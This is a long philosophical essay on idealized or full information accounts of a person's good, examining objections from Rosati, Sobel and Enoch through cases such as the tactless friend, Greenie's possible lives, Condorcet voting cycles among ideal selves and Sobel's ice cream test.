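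Beaulieu answers that a person's ideals are among her motives. If the irritable person really wants to be patient, A+ starts with that desire as well as the temper. This seems right, and it fits Williams's broad view of what belongs in a motivational set. But vivid knowledge of a patient person's life might make A+ give up the ideal as easily as the temper, and A would then have to decide whether A+ had found a flaw in the ideal or had merely stopped caring about it.

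The same difficulty arises for changes that nobody would choose. Rosati argued that becoming fully informed would alter a person so much that she might, for all we know, acquire traits we would find repugnant. For example, someone who had lived through the griefs of a thousand possible lives might grow numb to grief and want A to waste less time on it.

Beaulieu argues that the changes the account postulates do not undermine the authority of A+ because they are beneficial, but does not settle by what standard they are beneficial. If they are beneficial because A+ approves of them, the argument is circular, since someone who had become numb might approve of being numb. If they are beneficial by a standard independent of A+, then not everything that is good for A depends on what A+ wants. The remaining possibility is that they are beneficial because A, as she is now, would welcome them. This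 reading is the most promising and is close to Rosati's own test, but it covers only people who would welcome the changes, and the tactless friend might regard her new empathy as a loss of nerve.

### Loeb's dilemma

Most of these problems come from the great distance between A and A+. Don Loeb argued, also in 1995, that a smaller improvement would cause a different problem. *Goodness and Rational Desire* (2008), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, presents his argument clearly. Full information accounts try to respect two principles. One is that how well things go for a person depends substantially on what she desires. The other is that it depends substantially on how well informed she is and how well she can put her information together. Loeb claimed that an account can accommodate either principle but not both.

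Brandt's theory does well on the first. He counted a desire as rational if it would survive exposure to all the relevant available information, presented "in an ideally vivid way". The available information is what the person could learn from the science of her own time. She takes it in while alert, in plenty of detail and without doubting it, more than once if necessary. This changes her rather little, so the desires that remain are recognizably hers.

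They may not be much better, however. A heavy smoker's desire for cigarettes in 1900 might have survived everything that the science of the time could tell him, and Brandt's test would then count it as rational. The lecture notes raise two questions about the test, why only established science should count and whether exposure to the truth corrects desires. The second problem would remain even if science were complete, since many smokers today know the facts and want to smoke anyway.

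Railton avoids both restrictions by consulting an improved self who knows all the facts and can use them. But then the desires that matter belong to the improved self. Basing a person's good on her own desires was attractive partly because it explained why she is motivated to pursue that good. That explanation fails if her good depends on the desires of somebody much cleverer who has experienced things she never will.

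Zhuang argues similarly against Railton, using the example of David, who is miserable in a foreign country. David feels like turning on the radio, which has only boring news, and doesn't know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Does the idealized David want him to go? If we can't tell, Zhuang thinks the account risks circularity, because we can say only that David's good is whatever he would think good. If we can tell because David already loves music, then his good depends on his present state of mind, which Zhuang considers incompatible with Railton's realism. And if we can tell only because David would come to love music once idealized, this gives the actual David no reason to go, since he may have no feeling for music and would not enjoy the festival.

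The last part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because Railton's advisor knows what the festival would be like for the actual David. If the actual David would be bored all evening, the idealized David has good reason not to send him, even if the idealized David loves music. If the first song would enchant the actual David, as Zhuang says happened to some musicians when they first heard music, it does seem good for him to go, even if the idea doesn't appeal to him beforehand. The middle part is also doubtful, because Railton denied only that a person's good depends on her opinions about it, not that it depends on facts about her psychology. But neither reply helps with the tactless friend, since she would get nothing out of being tactful.

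Both principles in Loeb's dilemma are matters of degree, so an account might partly satisfy each, and Norlin suggests one that could. He points out that Rosati's arguments apply only to accounts on which the advisor knows everything about the person's options. He thinks Rosati might accept an account on which "full information" means everything the person herself is capable of knowing.

This deals with the smoker in 1900, if we take "capable" to refer to his own abilities and not to the science of his time. He could easily have understood that smoking causes cancer if anyone had been able to tell him. The tactless friend can likewise understand *that* her remarks hurt people, even if she cannot feel what it is like. An advisor with that much information would still be recognizably her. (Tubert's suggestion that the advisor need only deliberate soundly about the matter at hand is a similar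 compromise.)

The drawback is that people's limitations then restrict what can be good for them. If someone cannot imagine what close friendship is like, her advisor could not imagine it either and would see little point in recommending it. It would be strange if friendship did her less good because she could not imagine it beforehand, particularly if she would love it once she had it.

### Whether a person's good must appeal to her

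The case of friendship suggests that Rosati's first two premises may be the real problem. If something can be good for a person even though neither it nor her advisor's recommendation appeals to her, it matters less that A+ is a stranger. Rosati therefore needs an argument for the connection between a person's good and what she can care about, and she defended that connection at length in 1996.

In *Internalism about a person's good*, Sarch (2010) rejects five arguments that Rosati gave for internalism, though he agrees that her version, two-tier internalism, is the best formulation. Roughly, it holds that a thing can be good for a person only if she would care about it in certain improved conditions, and only if she would also care, in ordinary good conditions, about what she would want in the improved ones. Sarch argues that no substantive theory of well-being is consistent with this. If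 he is right, Rosati's requirement gives no special reason to reject full information accounts, since their competitors fail it too. It seems more likely that the requirement is too strict than that every theory of well-being is false.

Hawkins keeps only part of the requirement. She describes a newspaper writer called Samia, whose work others say is good for her in itself, and good for her now. Samia gets no pleasure from writing and sees no value in it. It leaves her depressed and drained, and she does it only to make a living. It is very hard to believe that writing is good for her in itself. Hawkins concludes that something is a basic good for a person at a given time only if she responds to it positively at that time or has an ongoing attachment to it, such as a friendship she isn't thinking about at the moment. If she is unaware of the thing, it is a basic good for her only if she would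 have responded positively had she been aware of it.

This condition applies only to goods a person already has. Hawkins doesn't think possible future goods have to attract the person in advance. On her view, the best choice for someone is the one that leads toward the best continuation of her life, and some of the best continuations may require new skills, new goals or changes in the person herself. Continuations of this kind are the hardest to appreciate beforehand, so the best choice for someone may be one she doesn't recognize as good at all.

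If Hawkins is right, Rosati's argument fails at premise 2. Suppose the tactless friend would come to treasure her friendships if she learned some empathy. Then learning it could be good for her now, even if A+'s wish that she learn it doesn't motivate her yet. This is a better reply to Rosati than Norlin's, because it doesn't depend on how many people would listen to their advisors.

Hawkins's argument gives less support to full information accounts than one might expect. A person can come to respond positively to almost anything, including a cult that she would now find horrifying. Hawkins can accept this, because she offers only a necessary condition for something's being good, and ranks possible continuations of a person's life by how much good each contains, less the bad. A full information theorist has to let A+ do the ranking, and A can again ask why that particular person's preferences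 should settle which changes would be good for her. Hawkins gives us reason to believe that people can be blind to their own good, but a further argument is needed to show that their good consists in what A+ wants for them.

### How much the advice model helps

The advice model was meant to stop differences between A and A+ from distorting A's reasons, and Shemmer notes that it helps with the laborer. The laborer's better self still loves theorems, but the laborer's reasons now depend on what that self would want him to want. The better self knows that the laborer has never learned any mathematics and would get nothing from a hard problem, so he may want something different for him. He could also want the laborer to take an evening class, if the laborer would come to enjoy it.

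A+ can adapt her advice to the tactless friend as well. Since A cannot sense when a remark will hurt, telling her to be sensitive would not help, and A+ might prefer that she follow a simple rule, such as never mentioning a friend's faults unless the friend asks. This rule suits A's limitations just as leaving the court suits the squash player's temper. But on most days the squash player probably agrees with A+ that hitting people with rackets is wrong. Her better self is calmer than she is, but otherwise much like she was before the match. The tactless friend, by contrast, has never cared about sparing people's feelings. However well the rule fits her abilities, its purpose comes from A+, and she can still ask why she should adopt it.

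In Shemmer's example, A+ undergoes a religious conversion while becoming fully informed, and his whole outlook on life comes to differ from A's. His information permits the conversion but does not require it. A+ now thinks it desirable that A convert too, but A hears of this and still finds converting unreasonable. A+ could take account of A's doubts and recommend a gentler route, perhaps a few conversations with a priest, but he would still be recommending it for the sake of a faith that A doesn't share.

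Shemmer uses the case to propose that when the information does not rationally require what A+ chose, A+ cannot justifiably want A to do something that would be unreasonable for A. This restriction would handle the conversion, because A+ could have had the same information and remained an unbeliever. It is less clear that it would handle the tactless friend, because A+ needed empathy to get the information. If empathy inevitably made A+ care about the friends, A+ could not have become fully informed without wanting to spare them.

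It also doesn't help much that A+ is, in some sense, A. Shemmer compares A+ to John, who wants his neighbor to clean their shared path more often. John's wish is about the neighbor, but it serves John's goals and is no guide to what is good for the neighbor. A+'s wishes about A likewise come from A+'s goals, which may not be A's.

Smith's account of how advice motivates people, which relies on their capacity to make their desires more coherent, has the same problem. The tactless friend can accept the account but deny that *her own* desires, made coherent, would support A+'s wish. As she sees it, A+ not only made her existing desires more coherent but also gained a concern for other people's feelings that she has never had.

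## Sobel's objection that no single mind could judge every possible life

The tactless friend can deny that A+ speaks for her, but she assumes that A+ has a definite view about how she should live. A year before Rosati's paper, Sobel (1994) questioned that assumption in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*. On a full information account, A+ has to know what every life open to A would be like and also prefer some of those lives to others. Sobel argued that nobody could do both, and called the approach "unworkable".

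Consequentialists often judge an action in two steps. They first work out how good each affected person's life would be for that person, then combine these judgments in some morally acceptable way. Critics had mostly attacked the second step, but Sobel thought the first was at least as doubtful. If nobody can say how good a life is for the person living it, there is nothing to add up or average. The objection also threatens Mill's test, because his competent judges must be fully acquainted with both of the things they compare.

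### How A+ could learn about a life

Suppose A could become a nun, a soldier or an engineer. Before A+ can say which life would be best for her, she has to find out what each is like. Sobel's argument goes through the ways in which she might do so:

- A+ relies on reports. She then misses whatever only experience can reveal.
- A+ lives the lives herself.
  - If she remembers earlier lives during later ones, the memories change how the later lives feel, and she doesn't learn what they would be like for A.
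  - If she forgets each life before starting the next, she reaches a separate verdict in each and has no standpoint from which to combine them.

Someone who has never tasted pineapple can read that it is sweet and sharp and still not know how much he would like it. Reports of what a life is like have the same problem. Most people know most lives only through reports, and an AI may know every life only that way. The limits of reports needn't mean that experience reveals facts beyond the reach of science. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, calls knowledge of what a life is like from the inside "phenomenal information", and allows that it may be ordinary physical information represented in a special way.

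If experience is just another way of representing the facts, then it matters how A+ represents them. J. David Velleman had made this point in 1988 against Brandt's test of ideally vivid exposure to the facts, arguing that the same facts arouse different desires when they are represented differently. Suppose a student is considering becoming a surgeon. She could study a table of working hours and survival rates, watch a film of a night shift, or read a novel about a surgeon's marriage. All three might be accurate, but one might make her want the job badly and another might put her off it. Asking for the most vivid version doesn't help much, because a film can make a patient's gratitude as vivid as a patient's death. So before we can say what the informed student would want, we have to decide how to inform her, and we can't decide that from the facts alone.

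One natural answer is that living a life is the privileged way of representing it, since A will have to live it and not watch it. This is probably the best reason for making A+ go through all the lives herself, though it asks a lot of her. (Loeb, who largely agreed with Sobel, worried that learning enough would take lifetimes.)

Campbell illustrates the problem with letting A+ keep her memories of earlier lives. If all of A's possible lives include November 1963, President Kennedy's assassination would shock A in any of them, but it would shock A+ only the first time. Some lives depend throughout on what the person doesn't know. A woman who has never left her valley and doesn't know that women elsewhere become engineers may be content in a way that A+ cannot be after forty years as an engineer. A+ can milk the same cows, but she is living a different life from the one A would have lived.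 A judge who started in the valley would have a different impression of it, and there doesn't seem to be a correct order in which to experience the lives.

Sobel therefore thought A+ would have her best chance if she lived each life with no memory of the others and regained all her memories at the end. Campbell compares this to a dream that the dreamer takes for reality while it lasts and remembers vividly on waking.

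Inside each life, A+ now feels what A would feel, but she also judges as that life has taught her to judge. When the memories return, she needs some outlook from which to assess them all. In a LessWrong post, crazy88 and a co-author explain why Sobel doubted that she could make this assessment. Suddenly recalling a life from one outlook may be very unlike living it from another. Someone who has just recovered memories of a hundred lives without religion may recall the nun's joy at prayer much as people recall being drunk. She knows that the joy occurred and how strong it was, but she may no longer see in it what the nun saw.

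Sobel also worried that the whole process might drive this judge mad. Defining A+ as sane may not help, because perhaps anyone similar enough to A to set the standard for A's good would go mad, leaving no suitable judge. He also worried that A+ might conclude that A would be better off dead. A person who had suffered severe brain damage might think the same about her own life, because she was comparing it with her life before the injury instead of asking how good it was in its own right.

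These worries seem less serious than the others because they concern what might happen to a human being who went through this ordeal, and a defender can imagine a tougher mind that still has A's tastes. An A+ who remembers from the inside how much A enjoys her breakfast is also less likely to despise A's life. But the many verdicts would remain a problem even if A+ were perfectly sane and kind.

### Rosati on opposed lives

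In the second half of her paper, Rosati reached a similar conclusion by thinking about character rather than memory. As Norlin explains, Rosati thought that choosing between lives could be very different from choosing between ice creams. Eating licorice ice cream rather than peach doesn't change a person's tastes. But a person deciding whether to spend her life attending kindly to other people or ignoring their feelings is also deciding which of her sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. Normal people can fully appreciate either life only if they are already a certain sort of person.

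A+ has to appreciate both lives, so she must feel a friend's embarrassment as keenly as the sympathetic person does and also know the ease of someone who never notices it. Rosati thought that only someone who could take on any personality could do this, and that such a person would have no character of her own from which to prefer one life to the other.

Norlin objects that this shows only that trying to imagine such an advisor leads to difficulties, not that one is impossible. He seems right, because someone can take on another character while keeping their own. An actor can play Iago and still have his own opinion of betrayal. Beaulieu also argued against Rosati that a person with a good enough memory could appreciate very different points of view. A woman who was devout at twenty and is an atheist at fifty can remember both, and she probably has a view about which was better.

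Rosati could answer by asking which character the actor returns to. If A+ returns to A's present character after sampling the lives, then A's present sensibilities decide whether she should develop different ones, and the tactless friend's advisor may well tell the friend to stay as she is. If A+ returns to some other character, we need to know why that one should settle the matter. The same problem arises for the fifty-year-old atheist. She remembers being devout, but she compares the two lives as an atheist, and a woman who had moved from atheism to faith might be just as sure of the opposite answer.

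The fact that A's present character is hers does not seem to be enough reason to let it decide. Horne (2022), in *Too many cooks*, rejects a similar proposal, that the ideal self closest to the actual person has priority. People idealize because they are often mistaken about what they want and value, so having changed very little is no special merit in an ideal self. Several ideal selves may also be equally close.

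Horne's example is Greenie, who wants what most people want, such as health and good relationships, and also wants very strongly to protect the environment. She could satisfy these desires as a marine biologist or a conservationist. If she were fully informed, she might find that she could also satisfy them as an eco-terrorist, with loyal comrades and an overwhelming sense of purpose. If one ideal self could grasp all these lives and found them equally attractive, it could not tell Greenie which to choose. If no single self could grasp them all, Greenie has several ideal selves, and the conservationist and the eco-terrorist would be horrified by each other.

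### Putting it to a vote

Greenie would have several judges even if nobody lost any memories. As crazy88 and the co-author point out, people's outlooks change over time, so her ideal self at thirty may disagree with her ideal self at sixty. Picking one age seems arbitrary, and the claim that all these selves would agree needs an argument, though perhaps they could settle disagreements by voting.

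This example is not Sobel's. Suppose that Greenie has only three possible lives, A, B and C. Three memory-wiped judges have each lived a different one and heard reports of the other two, and each prefers the life she lived.

| Judge | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lived life A | A | B | C |
| Lived life B | B | C | A |
| Lived life C | C | A | B |

The judge who lived A and the judge who lived C both prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. The judges who lived A and B prefer B to C, so B beats C by the same margin. But C also beats A by two votes to one, because the judges who lived B and C prefer C to A. The majorities form a cycle, so whichever life the panel picks, two of its three members prefer the same alternative. This is Condorcet's paradox, named after the French mathematician who described it in 1785.

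Other voting methods don't produce a winner here either. If only first choices count, each life gets one vote. Horne also discusses the Borda count, which, for three options, gives two points for first place, one for second and none for third. Each life then gets three points.

Most panels would not be so balanced. Suppose a fourth judge joins who has lived a life just like A, except that she took up the cello, and she ranks the three lives as the first judge does. The Borda totals become five for A, four for B and three for C, so A wins. But any life can vary in countless small ways. If three more judges join who have lived slight variants of life C and vote as the third judge does, C wins with nine points to A's eight and B's four. The winner depends on how many variants of each life the panel includes, and nothing about Greenie determines how finely to divide her possible lives.

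The judges could say how strongly they prefer one life to another, which would give the panel more information. But if the conservationist gives her life nine out of ten and the terrorist gives hers seven, they may just be using the scale differently. The strength of different people's preferences is hard to compare, and crazy88 and the co-author note that the same problem arises for one person at different times.

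A vote can also fail because each judge prefers the life she is not leading. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, Bykvist asks what is best for someone who will prefer being unmarried if she marries, and being married if she stays single.

Horne thinks the technical problems with voting can be solved but prefers to let the actual person choose which ideal self to heed. A vote among ideal selves may produce advice that doesn't motivate Greenie, whereas a judge she has chosen is more likely to motivate her. But this leaves the most important question to Greenie, who is the least informed of them all. If she can appoint either the conservationist or the terrorist, a conservationist judge can tell her how to live as a conservationist but has no authority over whether she should be one.

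### Campbell's ranking of how lives feel

Campbell avoids the disagreement by asking A+ only which life felt better to live, not which one she wants A to lead. His A+ lives each life without memory of the others, as often as she likes, and then remembers them all. She compares the lives in pairs, giving two points to the one that felt better and none to the other, or one point to each if she can't confidently say which felt better.

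Suppose life X feels about as good as Y, and Y about as good as Z, but X feels clearly better than Z. Treating "about as good" as "equal" would give a contradiction. Under Campbell's point system, X scores three, Y two and Z one, which is a sensible order. He says the ranking should be "accurate, even if not perfectly precise".

He is right about this if every life has a place on a single scale of satisfaction and A+ can tell two lives apart whenever the gap between them is larger than some fixed amount. If X is more satisfying than Z, then X beats every life that Z beats, and any life that beats X also beats Z. X and Z may tie if they are close, but X can never finish with fewer points, so A+'s imprecision never puts two lives in the wrong order.

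The assumption about the scale is harder to defend. Campbell considers someone who thinks that eating a good Thai meal and playing catch with one's son are too different to compare. He suggests adding a hair to the food, then a huffy waiter and too much spice, until playing catch is clearly more satisfying. He concludes that the two experiences were always on the same scale but too close in value to rank. But the example shows only that a bad enough meal is worse than a game of catch. If the original meal and the game had been almost equal, the hair alone should have made the game clearly better, and it may not have. Campbell can reply that people's judgment is too imprecise to register one hair. That may be true, but someone who denies that the two were ever on one scale can also explain the hesitation.

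Campbell admits that he knows of no adequate solution to the problem of the many voices if lives have no satisfaction level independent of A+'s judgment. His A+ therefore works best as a way to measure satisfaction, which gives her evidential rather than constitutive authority. Satisfaction is also only part of what people care about. Campbell notes that a serial killer's life might be the most satisfying one for someone, and that most people's ideal selves would hopefully not want that life for them.

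### Judging a life without having lived it

In a 2006 dissertation defending a desire-based view of well-being, Anton Tupa denied that A+ has to live the lives. He argued that she could assess them flawlessly from facts that can be stated in words, and he doubted that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important sense. He also thought that Sobel was asking for judgments more perfect than even our most reliable everyday ones.

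Tupa is surely right about many cases. Nobody has to try being beaten up every day to know it would be bad for her, and someone who knew A well enough might know that A would hate the army by the second week. His proposal also removes the problems with memory, since A+ learns about the lives without becoming anybody else.

It works less well when the difficulty is how much an experience matters. Even if A+ knows exactly how much joy and loneliness the convent would bring A, she still has to weigh them, and a nun would probably weigh them differently from a soldier. If A+ uses A's present concerns, then whether A should change again depends on A's present character. Velleman's objection also returns, because A+ now has only representations of the lives, and the facts about the convent might attract her when represented one way and repel her when represented another.

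Tupa could reply that an ideal mind would respond in the same way however the facts were presented. But two minds could each be consistent in this way, and one might always be drawn to the convent while the other never was. If only one of these responses is correct, A+ is worth consulting because she gets it right, and her authority is evidential. If neither is more correct, there are again two judges who disagree. Tupa's argument therefore supports the claim that an ideal judge is useful more strongly than the claim that her preferences make a life good.

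### Accepting that some lives cannot be ranked

Another reply is that a theory of a person's good need not rank every pair of lives. A definition of baldness that set an exact number of hairs would be worse for being so precise. Likewise, if some of Greenie's informed selves recommend one life and some recommend another, perhaps neither life is better for her. A defender of the full information account could then hold that one life is better for her than another only if all her informed selves prefer it.

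In the example of the three judges, suppose there is also a life D, which all of them rank last. They still can't choose among A, B and C, but they agree that each is better than D, and they don't need a voting rule to reach that verdict. Their preferences could even make it true that D is worse for Greenie. This is the best of the replies for anyone who wants to keep the judge's constitutive authority, because it doesn't assume an independent fact for the judges to discover.

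But one of the judges has lived life D. People get used to a great deal, and after decades in D she might have come to prefer it. Her vote would then prevent the others from ruling it out. We could exclude her on the ground that D had warped her judgment, but the other judges' lives have shaped their judgment too, and we would need a further standard to decide whose had been warped. With enough possible lives, there may be very little that every informed self agrees on.

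The choices that remain open are also the ones people most want help with. Horne thinks it sensible to toss a coin between two equally appealing boxes of cereal but not between two lives. But people who believe in objective values often accept that several lives could be equally worthwhile for someone, or impossible to compare, so they too may have to choose between lives by tossing a coin.

### Asking for less information

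Norlin had pointed out that a theory requiring less information might escape Rosati's criticisms. Mark Murphy made the same point about both Rosati's and Sobel's criticisms in his 1999 paper on the simple desire-fulfillment theory, though he preferred to do without hypothetical desires altogether. Sobel himself later defended the appeal to informed desires, although he had rejected full information accounts.

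A modest requirement works well for Williams's drinker. He needs to learn one fact about the bottle, and he can learn it without first living a different kind of life. There is one judge with one outlook, so there are no separate outlooks to combine, and the judge's preference could still be what makes it bad for him to drink.

Limiting what the judge knows works less well for choices between whole lives, because it is hard to say how much A+ should know. She could be given whatever information leaves her best able to judge, but that relies on a standard of good judgment that doesn't come from her. Any other limit looks arbitrary, and moving it might change the answer. Suppose Greenie would love Morris dancing (Horne's example) but has never tried it or wanted to. If the modest judge doesn't know what dancing would do for her, then on this view it isn't good for her, which is as odd as the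 same result about friendship. If the judge does have to know that, it presumably has to know the same about her other options, and the requirement is no longer very modest. A judge with limited information can therefore be the final authority on simple mistakes, but is much less plausible as the final authority on how to live.

### A panel that only gives evidence

Most of these problems become less serious if the judge's verdict is only evidence of what is valuable. crazy88 and the co-author make this point about coherent extrapolated volition, a 2004 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. He suggested that the builders of a very powerful AI should have it work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster", among other improvements, and be guided by the answer. The proposal resembles a full information account, but crazy88 and the co-author read it as a way of finding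 out what is valuable to people rather than a definition of it. Such a method can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer.

They consider a version for one person, based on an idea from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of her, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, and appoint some of them to a parliament, where they would vote and make trades. Each member develops along only one path, so none has to lose and recover memories. In the post, they say they would consider themselves better informed about what they value if they knew what such a parliament had decided about their own lives.

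They also mention several weaknesses. No member would have the experience to compare its own life with all the others, and the members might still look down on the actual person's limited life. If most of her possible lives would drive her mad, choosing members at random could produce "a vote by the mad". The AI's builders might also have moral obligations to accurate simulations.

Trading might sometimes get the members past a deadlock, but different rules for trading would presumably produce different bargains. That would defeat the view that the bargain is what makes a life good for Greenie. It matters less if she only wants advice, because she could try several sets of rules and see whether they agreed. If every set ranked life D last but left A, B and C tied, she would still have good evidence against D, and she would know that learning more about the other three might not make it easier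 to choose among them.

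## Enoch's question of why the judge should be improved at all

Rosati doubted that a fully informed judge could speak for the actual person, and Sobel doubted that one mind could judge every life open to her. In *Why idealize?*, Enoch (2005) raised a different objection to the whole family of such theories, one that applies even if both doubts are answered. He supposed for the sake of argument that improved judges always reach the right verdicts, but asked why the judge should be improved at all if the judge's verdict is what *makes* something right.

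The complaint applies to any theory of well-being, reasons for action or morality that gives the judge constitutive authority. Anyone who treats the verdict of an imagined observer or a well-informed computer only as evidence can answer the complaint, because better-informed judges are more likely to be right.

### Charging the watch

If you use a watch to tell the time, you can make it more reliable by charging the battery or cleaning the mechanism. Enoch points out that these improvements make sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever your watch showed, a watch with a dying battery would be right by definition, and charging it could not make it more accurate.

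Enoch calls this the "natural" rationale for idealization. A subjectivist can't use it, because she thinks there is no independent fact that a person's actual desires could fail to match.

Leagues want football referees with good eyesight because the rules require a referee to award a goal only when the ball has crossed the line, and whether it has crossed doesn't depend on her. So she is not the counterexample she may seem to be, even though her award makes the goal count. If a goal were whatever she felt like awarding, leagues would no longer have this reason to test her eyes.

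### Results and ordinary practice

A subjectivist might say instead that improved judges give better answers. If actual desires settled what was good for people, it would be good for the woman in Sobel's example to marry her high school sweetheart, but it plainly would not be. Enoch replies that giving the right answers is not enough to recommend a theory, since philosophers could in principle construct many theories that do so. He wants a reason for improving the judge that doesn't depend on the answers the judge gives.

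Enoch also thinks that subjectivists' own starting points favor actual desires. Williams wanted a person's reasons to be able to explain what she does, and Railton wanted a person's good to engage that very person. Both concerns seem to be about people as they are. In his view, philosophers begin with actual desires, notice that these give absurd results, and bring in an improved judge to patch the theory. This is like someone who says the time is whatever his watch shows, notices that it shows noon at sunset, and then says he meant what the watch would show with a new battery.

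This diagnosis matters because Enoch admits, in a passage Sobel quotes, that if the original concerns had been neutral between actual and improved responses, the better results would have been reason enough to idealize.

Sobel doubts the diagnosis because critics constantly complain that nobody can know what a fully informed person would want. A philosopher who was rigging a theory to get the answers he liked would be unlikely to choose a judge whose verdicts are so hard to know. This point is fair but limited, because the philosopher may know that the judge would advise against the miserable marriage without knowing what it would say about most lives.

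The philosopher David Lewis suggested another rationale, based on how people ordinarily justify their beliefs about value. Someone who isn't sure whether living by the sea would be good for her might picture it in detail or rent a house there for a winter. She will trust her desire more afterwards. A theory that appeals to informed desires takes this practice to its limit.

Enoch is willing to accept that people do this, but he thinks the best explanation is that they believe, perhaps implicitly and perhaps falsely, that vivid acquaintance helps them detect values that exist independently. If so, the practice supports treating informed desires as evidence of value.

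A subjectivist can answer that if this belief is false, people should drop it and keep the practice. On this revisionary rationale, ordinary thought about value is partly confused, and the philosopher offers a replacement that preserves most of what mattered in it. Enoch allows that his arguments do not apply to this rationale. He concludes that, of the theories on which an ideal judge's responses make things right or good, only the revisionary ones are likely to be able to justify their idealization without being objectionably ad hoc.

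That conclusion is much weaker than Enoch's question suggests. Sobel notes that subjectivists have typically meant their accounts to be revisionary, citing Lewis, Brandt, Williams and Railton. They would have to admit that ordinary people mean something slightly different by "good", which most of them were ready to admit anyway.

If anything, Enoch seems too generous here. People who stop believing in astrology don't usually keep using it to choose wedding dates. If vivid imagination doesn't detect independent values, a revisionist needs another reason to trust the desires it produces.

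### The ice cream test

Sobel tried to give such a reason in his 2009 paper. He imagines a careful test of which flavor of ice cream someone likes best. The testers might cleanse her palate between samples, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't always affect the same flavor. They can do this without knowing which sample is which, and without any opinion about which flavor she ought to like. Their precautions give her an accurate impression of each ice cream, and her own preference then determines the result.

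Sobel thinks information serves the same purpose in larger choices. For example, people can easily be wrong about what it would be like to be married to a particular person. The improved judge has to get such facts right, but they are not facts about what is valuable, so a subjectivist can accept them and still hold that value comes from desire. Sidgwick had asked for much the same thing when he wrote of a person with "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of getting what she desires.

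Sobel argues that desires resting on an accurate forecast have more authority than other desires because they are more genuinely for their object. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart pictures years of happy companionship, but the marriage would be miserable, and she has no desire for a miserable marriage. Sobel doesn't deny that in the ordinary sense she wants to marry him, but he thinks her desire responds to the marriage she imagines rather than the one she would have.

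This is a good reply to the watch analogy. If the time were whatever your watch showed, the watch could not be wrong. But a desire has an object, and a person can be wrong about what that object is like even if nothing is valuable independently of desire. The ice cream taster also differs from the referee, because the rules determine what the referee should award once she has seen where the ball went, while nothing determines what the taster should prefer once she knows how the flavors taste.

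Sobel also denies that subjectivists have any special reason to start from actual desires. Enoch thought that only actual desires connect a person closely enough with her good. But if a man would like butter pecan ice cream once he tried it, his own tastes already connect him with it, even though he doesn't want any now. Parents appeal to this connection when they tell children to try something because they might like it. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be very odd for a visitor to refuse to ask because any desire she formed on their advice would be alien to her. Williams wanted to allow that people sometimes fail to be moved by their reasons, which would be impossible if reasons had to match their actual motives.

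If Sobel is right about this, the concerns that led people to subjectivism were always neutral, and Enoch admits that subjectivists would then need no further reason to idealize.

### What an accurate forecast leaves out

Enoch was not persuaded. He begins his rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, by repeating that philosophers who base normative facts on our responses usually privilege some of our actual responses over others. Sobel's explanation of why some responses are privileged seems better for some desires than for others.

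Sobel's argument works best when a person has a desire that rests on a mistake. The man who has never tasted pineapple is a harder case, because he has no mistaken desire to discount. To conclude that pineapple would be good for him, Sobel has to give authority to a desire that the man doesn't have but would have if he tried it. That desire would genuinely be for pineapple, but this doesn't explain why it should count before it exists. The butter pecan example helps only because we assume that the man would enjoy the ice cream. An opponent could say that the ice cream would be good for him because he would enjoy it, and that the hypothetical desire is just a sign of that enjoyment.

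A referee for Sobel's paper raised the related worry that the taster presumably wanted a flavor she would enjoy all along, so the test only tells her how to get what she already wants. Similarly, Williams's drinker wants gin and learns that this bottle doesn't contain any. Donald Hubin had defended a similar view, that the desires that count are the ones people actually have for things for their own sake. Sobel replies that Enoch can't appeal to this view, because Enoch thought that singling out those desires needed justification as much as idealization did.

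That may be a good reply to Enoch, but others can still adopt the simpler view. Reitsma (2026), in *Proceduralist Subjectivism and the Phenomenology of Practical Life*, defends a subjectivism of this kind and argues that it makes an idealized agent unnecessary. On this view, any basic desire that a person could satisfy gives her some reason to satisfy it. The drinker's basic desire is for gin, and petrol wouldn't satisfy it, so we don't need to ask what a better-informed drinker would want.

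The simpler view has more trouble when information would change what someone wants for its own sake. Suppose a man has never wanted children but would adore a daughter if he had one. Unless he has some very general desire, such as to be happy, having a daughter may not help him get anything he now wants. An accurate forecast of fatherhood might give him a new basic desire, which Sobel can count, but the man could reasonably wonder whether the forecast had changed him rather than informed him.

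Sobel's rationale also limits how far we may improve the judge. It supports better information and a fuller imagination, but other changes only if they help the judge see the options accurately. Michael Smith's furious squash player may already be picturing perfectly what it would be like to hit her opponent. Smith wants her better self to be calm, but the ice cream test gives no reason to calm her.

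Dale Dorsey, a philosopher at the University of Kansas, argues that critics and defenders of idealization both overlook how much its roles in a subjectivist theory can differ. He thinks subjectivism does require idealizing people's attitudes, but not in the way most subjectivists suppose. The squash player example shows why these roles should be distinguished, since a good reason to correct her beliefs may not be a reason to remove her anger.

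The rationale also doesn't remove Sobel's own earlier objection that nobody could know what every possible life would be like. He accepts that the rationale supports an idealization less the further it falls short of providing a perfect forecast, so the rationale is safest when used to justify modest improvements.

### Colors and room for error

In *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, Jurjako (2026) answers Enoch by comparing reasons with colors. According to an influential argument from the science of vision, colors depend on perceivers. On a simple version of this view, something is green if an ordinary perceiver would judge it green in normal light. A lettuce may look almost black under a red lamp, but it is still green, because a red lamp isn't normal light. The definition restricts whose responses count and under what conditions, without assuming that the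 lettuce is green independently of perceivers.

Jurjako explains reasons similarly. On this account, a fact is a reason for someone to do something if and only if she is disposed to do it on the basis of that fact in conditions where she is rational.

The analogy with color shows that a theory can restrict which responses count without presupposing an independent truth. But the responses that count for color are those of ordinary eyes in ordinary light. Someone who could distinguish a thousand times as many shades as anyone else would have no special authority about whether lettuce is green. If reasons are like colors, the natural judge is the person herself when she is sober, rested and free of obvious mistakes. This suits Jurjako, whose thin conception of rationality is, in its most basic form, close to choosing effective means to one's ends. It helps Railton much less, because his judge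 knows everything.

Jurjako idealizes mainly because people must be able to be wrong about their reasons. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006), a blog post, makes the same point about morality. If an act is wrong for you whenever you disapprove of it, you are already as morally discerning as you could be, so you can't make moral progress and there is no point in reflecting.

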